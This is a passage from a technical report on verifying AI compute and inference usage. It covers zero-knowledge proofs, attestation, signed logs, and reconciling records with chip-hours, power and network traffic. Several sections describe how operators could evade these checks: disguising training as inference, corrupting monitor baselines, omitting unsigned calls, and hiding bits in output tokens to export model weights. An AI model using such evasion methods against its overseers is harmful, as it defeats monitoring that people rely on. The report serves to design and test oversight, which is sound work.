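With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and the auditor doesn't have to trust any hardware. For a language model, the secret is usually the weights. The operator first publishes a hash of them and then proves a statement of this form:

there are weights W such that hash(W) = published hash and model(W, input) = output

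To do so, it rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of additions and multiplications and generates a short proof that the steps are consistent with one another. The auditor can check the proof with far less work than it took to create. Forging a proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography. The auditor must still check that the list of operations describes the model correctly.

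The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. Krishnan and colleagues consider the method practical only up to about 100 million parameters, with each request taking minutes to hours to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 16 tokens of text and 32 processor threads. A proof took 104 seconds for the smallest version tested and 526 seconds for the largest.

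Systems built for GPUs have gone far beyond 100 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested one of them, zkLLM, on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (2026), published in November, describes a faster system and compares several by their proving time per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second):

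| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| FlashProve | A much larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.56 per active parameter |

Part of Sable's advantage over zkLLM comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores. On a mixture-of-experts model, Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve per active parameter, partly because the operator has to commit to all the weights, including those that a token does not use.

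At Sable's rates, a proof for the earlier example of 1,500 tokens on a dense 70-billion-parameter model would take:

70 billion × 1,500 × 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds ≈ 50 to 79 seconds

An H100 at 10% utilisation answers the same request in about 2.1 seconds, so proving would take roughly 24 to 38 times as long as answering. Proving all million requests would take 14,000 to 22,000 GPU-hours, compared with four to seven for a random sample of 300. These figures are rough because they assume the rates hold for a model twice as large.

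The systems also differ in what they prove. zkLLM hides the weights but replaces some of the model's functions with approximations, so its proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the service normally runs. Sable specifies every rounding step, as exact recomputation does, but it is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs may leak information about the weights. FlashProve is zero-knowledge, but its figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens, where attention is a small part of the computation.

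*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that needs much less computation. The operator commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation with a Merkle tree, then reveals the values along one path through the network and the weights used there. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The auditor also sees some of the weights. The method is closer to a spot check than to a full proof, because one path covers only a small part of the calculation.

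Hiding the model can also make a compute audit harder. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model in small parts. Each proof is between 3.2 and 3.7 kilobytes regardless of layer width, so its size does not reveal the architecture. But an auditor can't calculate FLOP without knowing the number of active parameters, so the operator would have to disclose and prove that number as well. The tests covered layers up to 768 wide, compared with 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter example.

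Even a perfect proof shows only that the model gives this output for this input, not how the operator obtained the output. If 800 of the 1,000 input tokens came from a cache, the proof would still cover all 1,000, although the chip processed only 200. The operator could also generate the proof days later on different hardware.

The three methods therefore support different parts of a usage record:

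| Fact | Signed log | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The count that the signer reported | The true count, if the examined program counts tokens and the quote includes the result | The length of the input and output, if the statement includes them |
| Model | The name that the signer gave | The model, if the program hashes the weights and the quote includes the hash | The weights that give this output |
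| Chip | The type that the signer gave | The type and identity of the chip | None |
| Time | The latest date at which the operator could have written the entry | The time of the request, if the operator can't set the clock | None |
| Energy | The reading that the signer reported | The sensor's reading, if the quote includes it | None |

### A provider that does not sign

In the earlier example of a routed request, a gateway sends a 1,000-token prompt to provider A, whose 70-billion-parameter model fails after 200 output tokens. The gateway then sends the prompt to provider B, which returns a 500-token answer. In this version of the example, the gateway and provider B sign their records, but provider A does not.

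*AEX* (2026) describes signatures for chains of this kind. The party that issues a record signs hashes of the request and the complete output. A gateway that edits a prompt adds a record linking the old version to the new one, so an auditor can still connect a shortened prompt to the user's original. The developer tested a prototype on a simulated chain of gateway, proxy and provider. The signatures cover what passes between companies but do not cover what their chips do.

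In the example, B's signed entry matches the gateway's, so two companies vouch for the handoff, and B is answerable for its count of 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP. For the call to A, which performed 1.68 × 10^14 FLOP, or 44% of the two providers' total, the auditor has only the gateway's statement that it sent the prompt and received 200 tokens before the failure. The auditor can't tell which model A ran, whether it generated hidden reasoning tokens, or whether it passed the request on. The gateway can copy A's usage figures into its own log and sign them, but this proves only that the gateway reported them.

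If the gateway leaves out the call to A, the remaining signatures are still valid and the Merkle root still matches. The auditor then counts 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP for the two providers instead of 3.78 × 10^14, and only a record from A could reveal the difference. Attestation at B would not help, because B never received the first attempt.

A regulator could discourage unsigned calls by counting them as if the provider had used its largest model. If A's largest model had 400 billion parameters, the 1,200 tokens would count as 9.6 × 10^14 FLOP, nearly six times the true figure. Operators would have a reason to choose providers that sign. But the rule would apply only to calls that the gateway disclosed, so it would also give the gateway a stronger reason to hide unsigned calls.

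### Ansari's ratings

Ansari rates these methods on the same scales as the monitoring mechanisms discussed earlier. The ratings against a dishonest deployer, usually the operator in an audit, are as follows:

| Method | Readiness | Low-capability deployer | Medium-capability deployer | State-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Deployable | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
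| Attestation by a TEE | Near-term | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| Hardware certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Requires R&D | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

Attestation is feasible in the near term because the hardware is already available. Google rents out protected virtual machines, Amazon has protected areas on ordinary processors, and Nvidia documents a protected mode for its H100 and B200 chips. But none of the four vendors Ansari examined offers attested answers through its model service. A certificate for each output would tie the answer to the input, the weights and the TEE, much like an attested entry in the IETF draft. Ansari labels such certificates "requires R&D", which means roughly 5 to 10 years.

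The poor ratings for zero-knowledge proofs reflect their lack of availability more than any weakness. Ansari rates them inadequate against a state-level deployer because no vendor offers them, although they depend less on the deployer's honesty than any other method in the table. He also judges the cost of proving to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. That is still true of proving every request at the rates in *Sable*, which appeared two months after his paper, but proving a small sample now looks much more affordable.

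The top ratings for signed tool calls and reasoning could mislead a compute auditor. Anthropic and Google sign this data so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. This works when the deployer is a customer building a product on their models. But when Anthropic or Google is the operator under audit, it holds the signing key and can sign a false record. Ansari notes that these signatures don't give outsiders proof of where the data came from. The second rater scored this method one step less ready than he did.

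### Revealing only totals

Even when detailed logs are secure, they expose customers and trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could instead issue "workload receipts", signed statements of what each chip computed, and combine the receipts before anyone outside the company sees them.

Suppose three chips issue receipts for 9 × 10^19, 7 × 10^19 and 5 × 10^19 FLOP of inference in a month. A guarantee processor checks the signatures, adds the figures and signs a new receipt for 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. It can then issue a simpler receipt showing only that the total was below the cap of 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The regulator learns that the operator complied, but not who its customers were, which models they used or how busy the service was.

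The receipts have to identify the intermediate results they cover, because chips that share a model pass work to one another and could otherwise count it twice. Petrie and colleagues also mention an unsolved problem that they expect to be solvable. An operator could do some of the computing elsewhere and bring in the result as ordinary input. In inference, a chip without a guarantee processor could generate a long chain of reasoning, which a chip with one would then receive as part of a prompt. The receipt would count only the processing of that text, not its generation.

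An auditor who sees only the total cannot run most of the tests used in this field, because they require individual records to recompute or compare with customers' invoices. The auditor can examine the counting program in advance, for example to see how it treats attention and cached tokens, and attestation can show that this program produced the total. But an error in the program would affect every receipt, and the auditor would have no odd-looking records to help them notice it.

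A receipt that gives only an upper limit is even harder to use. If two affiliated companies each certify that they stayed below 3 × 10^20 FLOP, together they may have used almost 6 × 10^20, and a regulator enforcing a cap on their combined use could not tell whether they had complied. Exact totals can be added, but they reveal more about each company's business.

Totals also work only for claims that a program can check. Petrie and colleagues note that some claims are too imprecise for this, and suggest in those cases letting the auditor's representative read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. A claim to have kept within a limit on inference for AI research is probably too imprecise, since a receipt would not show what a request was for.

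To show compliance with a cap on total inference, an operator could keep most of its records private without new hardware by storing totals in the Merkle tree. Each node would contain the combined FLOP of the entries below it and their hash, so the root would commit the operator to both the records and their sum. The regulator would receive the root and the total, and the auditor would then check a random sample, as described earlier. A sample of 300 would require the operator to open only 0.03% of its million records.

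## Reconciling records with chips, power and network traffic

A request that an operator leaves out of its log still uses chip time and electricity, and its answer usually travels out of the building over the network. An auditor who measures chip use, power and network traffic can look for missing records without knowing which requests are missing.

Compute accounting does this by subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − hours explained by verified workloads

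*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how reconciliation would work for a limit on training. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets a verifier check it. The data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation, so it doesn't have to explain every hour.

### Counting chips and hours

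Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in a data centre with export and purchase records, but serial-number labels are weak evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment runs.

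An operator hiding its computing would instead try to keep working chips off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the metered power with the building's cooling and electrical equipment. To measure active hours, they would put an electricity meter on the unit that supplies each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Meters on single chips would be more precise but might require redesigning the server.

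*Near-Term Verification Methods*, which first appeared as a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out an audit based on a cloud provider's own records:

1. The provider compiles allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer, with utilisation or power data if it has them.
2. It calculates each job's FLOP from peak speed, utilisation and chip time, with the formula given earlier. If it can't measure utilisation, it applies a default value to the billed accelerator-hours or makes an estimate from power.
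3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks them against the total billed accelerator-hours.
4. It reports the totals with supporting records.

The provider carries out every step itself, and the paper acknowledges that most of its methods depend to some degree on documents a company could falsify. The third step can reveal a job that appears in the bills but not in the logs, or the reverse. But if the provider used billed hours to calculate FLOP in the second step, the totals will match regardless of how much computation the chips performed.

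Billed hours also leave out the provider's own use. A provider with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs and bills both show 5 million, the check succeeds without accounting for the other 2.2 million. An auditor should therefore also compare billed hours with the total hours available from the installed chips.

### Three ways to use sensors

Baker and colleagues propose three methods of compute accounting that use sensors outside the chips, so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator's software:

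| Method | Total computing | Part explained by declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient running | Active chip-hours | Declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation) |
| Estimate operations from power | Operations inferred from the sensors | Declared FLOP × operations executed per operation the model needs |
| Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Hours in which the power or data traffic fits a verified workload |

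The ratio in the second row matters mainly for training, where chips often repeat a calculation to avoid fetching a stored result. In inference, the ratio is normally one, so the method is easier to apply. An auditor can also combine all three methods for inference, but not for training, because the first two make conflicting assumptions about training.

For all of them, the auditor has to verify the declared work separately, for example by recomputing a sample.

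### Choosing a utilisation figure

No sensor directly measures how fast a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues put utilisation between below 1% and around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. An auditor who assumes that chips run efficiently therefore has to choose a utilisation figure, and a wrong choice can make an honest operator look guilty.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million accelerator-hours in 30 days. The chips run only inference at 10% utilisation, perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator declares all of it. An auditor who assumes 40% utilisation calculates that this work should have taken 18 million hours. The declaration is accurate, but it seems to account for only a quarter of the chip-hours, and the other 54 million appear to be missing. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, or about 40% of its 16-bit peak, those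 hours could have been used for a training run of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The opposite mistake is worse for enforcement. If the auditor assumes 10% but the operator has reached 40%, the declared work takes 18 million chip-hours but the auditor expects it to take 72 million. The accounts then balance even though the operator has three quarters of its chip time free for other uses.

Baker and colleagues would therefore set the figure high, but close to what similar operators achieve in practice rather than at the theoretical limit. They also suggest helping operators reach it. But an operator may have good reasons to stay below it, such as running smaller batches to give users faster answers.

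### How much can remain unexplained

Even a small unexplained share can be too large. If 5% of the 72 million hours remain unexplained, the remainder is 3.6 million accelerator-hours. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, this is enough for:

3.6 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Two such months exceed the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the operator instead used the hours for inference at 10% utilisation, one month would provide about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, above the 10^24 reporting trigger in the earlier example.

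The acceptable unexplained share depends on the operator's size and the length of the period. With 10,000 chips, an unexplained share of 5% would take about 19 months to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With 100,000 chips, the share would have to stay below about 0.8% to keep a year's unexplained compute under that threshold.

These figures assume that an operator could make good use of the unexplained hours. Minutes scattered across many chips are less useful for training than the same total time on a fixed set of chips running all month. But 5% of the hours on 100,000 chips equals 5,000 chips in constant use, and Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several groups of about that size do a large training run together.

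A remainder also doesn't prove a violation, because chips break down, wait for repairs and stand idle in case traffic surges. The auditor needs evidence of what happened in the unaccounted-for hours. In published work, researchers mostly look for it in the power supply.

### What an energy total can exclude

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work could fit within a metered energy total. They assume that the auditor trusts the meter and has confirmed that the declared work really ran. The auditor still can't be sure how much energy that work took, because the energy of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. If the auditor knows that the declared work ran in a certain 16-bit format, the range narrows to 1.10 to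 2.19 picojoules.

The energy total then leaves room for:

hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + uncertain overhead energy] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use, measured at 0.51 picojoules. The overhead is the power the chip draws for anything other than computing, and it was uncertain by 41.2 watts.

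The worst case arises when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is 312 trillion operations per second. As a share of that capacity, the hidden work could be:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16

The result exceeds one because the hidden work could use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs at twice the speed.

This is a ceiling that perhaps no real program could reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of programs that did the same declared work and used the same total energy, even though one program in each pair did extra work. That extra work was up to 41% of the chip's capacity. Total energy alone is therefore a poor basis for estimating operations, even on a single chip with a known number format.

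The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the auditor reruns the declared work on trusted hardware to learn how much energy it should take, and to 0.059 if the auditor can also assume that the hidden work resembles real model layers and that the overhead stays in a narrower range. The rerun requires knowing the clock speed of the operator's chip, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 1.

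Even an uncertainty of 0.059 represents a lot of compute in a large fleet. For 100,000 H100s over 30 days, 5.9% of peak capacity is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues tested A100s one at a time and give no bound for many chips that share a meter. They also read energy from counters inside the chips, whereas an outside meter would include conversion losses and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty.

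### Recognising workloads on one chip

Changes in a chip's power draw over time can reveal more about the kind of work it is doing than its total energy use does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training stands out mainly because it includes a step that updates the model's weights, which inference lacks.

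They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, each time fitting the classifier to three and testing it on the fourth. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training in three cases but only 48 to 88% in the other. An extra rule that flags the brief dip in current during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, which took readings from the chip's own sensors once a second. That study's accuracy averaged 98.2% across twenty kinds of disguise but was only 42.6% on the hardest. The outside probe's more important advantage is that the auditor owns it, whereas the operator's software could falsify the chip's own readings.

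Even 97% accuracy would leave a large gap in a big operator's accounts. If the auditor misclassified 3% of 72 million chip-hours, those 2.2 million hours would be enough for 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Random errors would average out over many recordings of the same chip, but an error caused by a particular model or disguise would recur each time.

Both studies had to show the classifier examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current only during the declared work, which was prefill, decoding and idle time on one H200. The monitor compares five-second stretches of current with these recordings and raises an alarm if three of five successive stretches look unusual.

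The study, published in November 2026, used 23.4 hours of recordings in total. The test day included 188 usable episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although 47 began while an earlier alarm was still active. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

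At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, far too many for a data centre. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because the test day included less than half an hour of declared inference and the rest was idle time. Even one false alarm per chip per year would give inspectors about 270 cases a day. An alarm also shows only that the work differed from the recordings, and the monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

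The recordings of declared work are the weakest part of the method. Kimpson used some of them to teach the monitor what declared work looks like and others to set the threshold for an alarm. An auditor could mismatch these two sets by mistake, without anyone cheating. In one version, the first set contained only decoding, while the second also contained idle time. The idle recordings were so unusual compared with the first set that they raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared decoding or idle time.

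Corrupt recordings had a similar effect. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed one hidden run completely and raised no alarm on declared work. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a simple test with known training would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recording and test the monitor with training that looks as much like the declared work as possible.

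The recordings also have to cover several days. With a short recording from one day, the method wrongly flagged an average of 29% of decoding from other days. All the AI workloads used one model with 168 million parameters, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for an operator with dozens of models, changing batch sizes and frequent software updates.

### From one chip to a data centre

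An auditor would probably have far fewer meters in a data centre than these experiments used, and the meters would be slower. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated what a single meter on the building's supply would record. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together in a steady rhythm that inference lacks.

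A program that followed this rhythm as it drifted detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Of eight kinds of disguise, one defeated the program in five-minute recordings, hiding training in up to 73% of them, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of runs with that disguise. In small experiments, training with the disguise took 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

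These results come from a simulated data centre, not a real one. The simulation assigns 90% of the AI workload's peak power to the main training run and treats several smaller training runs, which together use 5%, as ordinary background. The method might therefore reveal an inference site that had switched mostly to training, but the results give little evidence about whether it could detect a training run that used only 5% of peak power.

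The evidence for these checks, and for the network device described next, differs in scale:

| Check | Tested so far | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on hidden work from an energy total | Single A100s | All chips in a data centre |
| Classifier that recognises training | One H200 with an outside probe, several chip types with internal sensors | Clusters of many chips |
| Comparison with recordings of declared work | One H200 and one small model | Clusters that run many declared workloads |
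| Search for the rhythm of training | Simulated data-centre power | A meter on the building's supply |
| Hashing all network traffic | Software simulation and existing components | Every link into and out of a data centre |

### Network traffic

Power use shows that chips were working but not which customer received the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that crosses the link and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator keeps the data. The auditor can later select some of the hashes and have a secure facility check that the data match them and that the declared workloads produced the answers. "Fingerprinting" here means making these hashes, not guessing the type of work from the traffic.

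Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signal on the relevant fibres, so the operator can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes, and the auditor can confirm that the operator has not altered them. The device also removes variable details of the traffic that could carry a hidden message, such as packet timing.

Such hashes would give an auditor of inference independent evidence of missing usage records. The device would hash any customer request and answer that crossed the link, even if the operator never logged the request. To find unlogged requests, the auditor would select hashes at random and ask for each one's usage record.

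Traffic volume would provide a cruder check. Services that stream their answers often send each token separately, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the extra packaging adds about 200 bytes per token. A million answers of 500 tokens each would produce about 100 gigabytes of this traffic. If an operator reported that many answers but its site sent 200 gigabytes, it might have left half of its answers out of its records. But hidden reasoning tokens never cross the link, and some services put several tokens in one message, so this check can't replace a token count.

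Inference for the operator's own research might produce no outside traffic if the results stay in the building. Cankaya and colleagues say that their device is meant to stop the results of hidden computing from leaving, and that it does not directly prevent the computing itself. But if the auditor's replay tolerates small rounding differences, they estimate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each output token. A site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then send out 40 million hidden bits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation could prevent most of this leakage.

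Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. However, they point to existing equipment that can process traffic at that speed.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler way to use the network, by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The link would be fast enough for the text of requests and answers but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. This would support a claim that certain chips do inference and not training, but it would not show how much inference they did. The auditor would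 need physical access but not the operator's code.

### What usage records add

Physical measurements can show that a chip was busy for an hour, but the auditor still has to decide whether the declared work accounts for that hour. Usage records make this possible for inference, because the auditor can use chip times measured for each model's input and output tokens instead of assuming a single utilisation figure.

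Suppose the auditor runs test requests on the operator's 70-billion-parameter model and finds that each input token takes 0.4 milliseconds of chip time and each output token 3.4 milliseconds. Three requests with the same total of 1,500 tokens would then take:

| Input tokens | Output tokens | FLOP | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 100 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 0.9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2.1 seconds |
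| 100 | 1,400 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 4.8 seconds |

An auditor who knew only the total FLOP could misjudge the chip time by a factor of five. The rates in this example are illustrative. Real rates vary with batch size, so the auditor would have to measure them at several levels of traffic. An operator that wanted to hide computing would benefit if the test ran slowly, so the auditor should compare the results with those of other operators that use the same chips and a similar model.

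Compute accounting also changes what an operator gains from a false record. Under a cap on inference alone, an operator would want to report too few tokens. If it also has to account for its chips, every token it leaves out adds to the chip hours it can't explain. An operator hiding a training run would instead want to report more inference than it performed. This makes published tests for overcharging, such as the token recount by Velasco and colleagues, more useful to a compute auditor, because they detect inflated counts.

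Combining a cap with compute accounting therefore constrains the operator from both sides. This works best when the cap is close to what the chips could do. If the cap is far above the operator's real use, the operator can report extra inference without reaching it, and the auditor has to rely on recomputation to find the false records.

Usage records can account only for inference, so the operator needs other records for training, software tests and any non-AI work on the same chips. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other types of chip or agreeing on a separate way to verify it.

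### Services that use several sites

An auditor at one data centre can't reconcile a service's records if some of its calls ran elsewhere. For example, the service described earlier divides a million queries among models with 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters. At 10% utilisation on H100s, the whole service takes about 363 accelerator-hours. If only the 70-billion-parameter model runs at the audited site, 147 of those hours are there.

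If the auditor subtracted the service's entire ledger from the site's chip-hours, the subtraction would include 216 hours that the service did not use there, which could hide 216 hours of undeclared work. Subtracting only the calls marked with this site would balance the accounts but leave 59% of the service's computation unchecked.

The auditor also can't confirm from one site that the other calls ran where the records say. A false location moves computing from one site's account to another's, and only someone who can see both accounts would notice that a call appears twice or not at all. Discarded answers from an outside provider and retries on another company's chips don't show up in the site's power use or chip-hours.

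The auditor therefore needs two sums. At each site, calls by all customers plus any other workloads should match the chip-hours available. Each operator's calls across all sites should add up to the total it declares. The first sum requires the records of every tenant in a shared data centre, or at least the cloud provider's totals for them. The second depends on the information sharing among providers and the records of chip location described earlier.

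### Undeclared sites

Compute accounting covers only the chips the auditor knows about, and the network device by Cankaya and colleagues does not address hidden data centres either.

Electricity use offers only a little help in finding data centres that an auditor doesn't know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. A utility can see that load but can't tell from its size alone whether it comes from AI, and it might see nothing if the site generates its own electricity. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, the site could perform about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. An auditor could therefore account for every hour at an operator's known data centres and still miss a training run above the EU threshold.

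Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is easier to monitor because few companies take part in making advanced chips, while data centres are harder to find because distributed training can make many small sites work as one. Chips already in use when tracking began could enter the list of tracked chips only through self-reports and inspections. If an owner failed to report some of them, the auditor might have to learn of them from an employee, a supplier or an intelligence agency.
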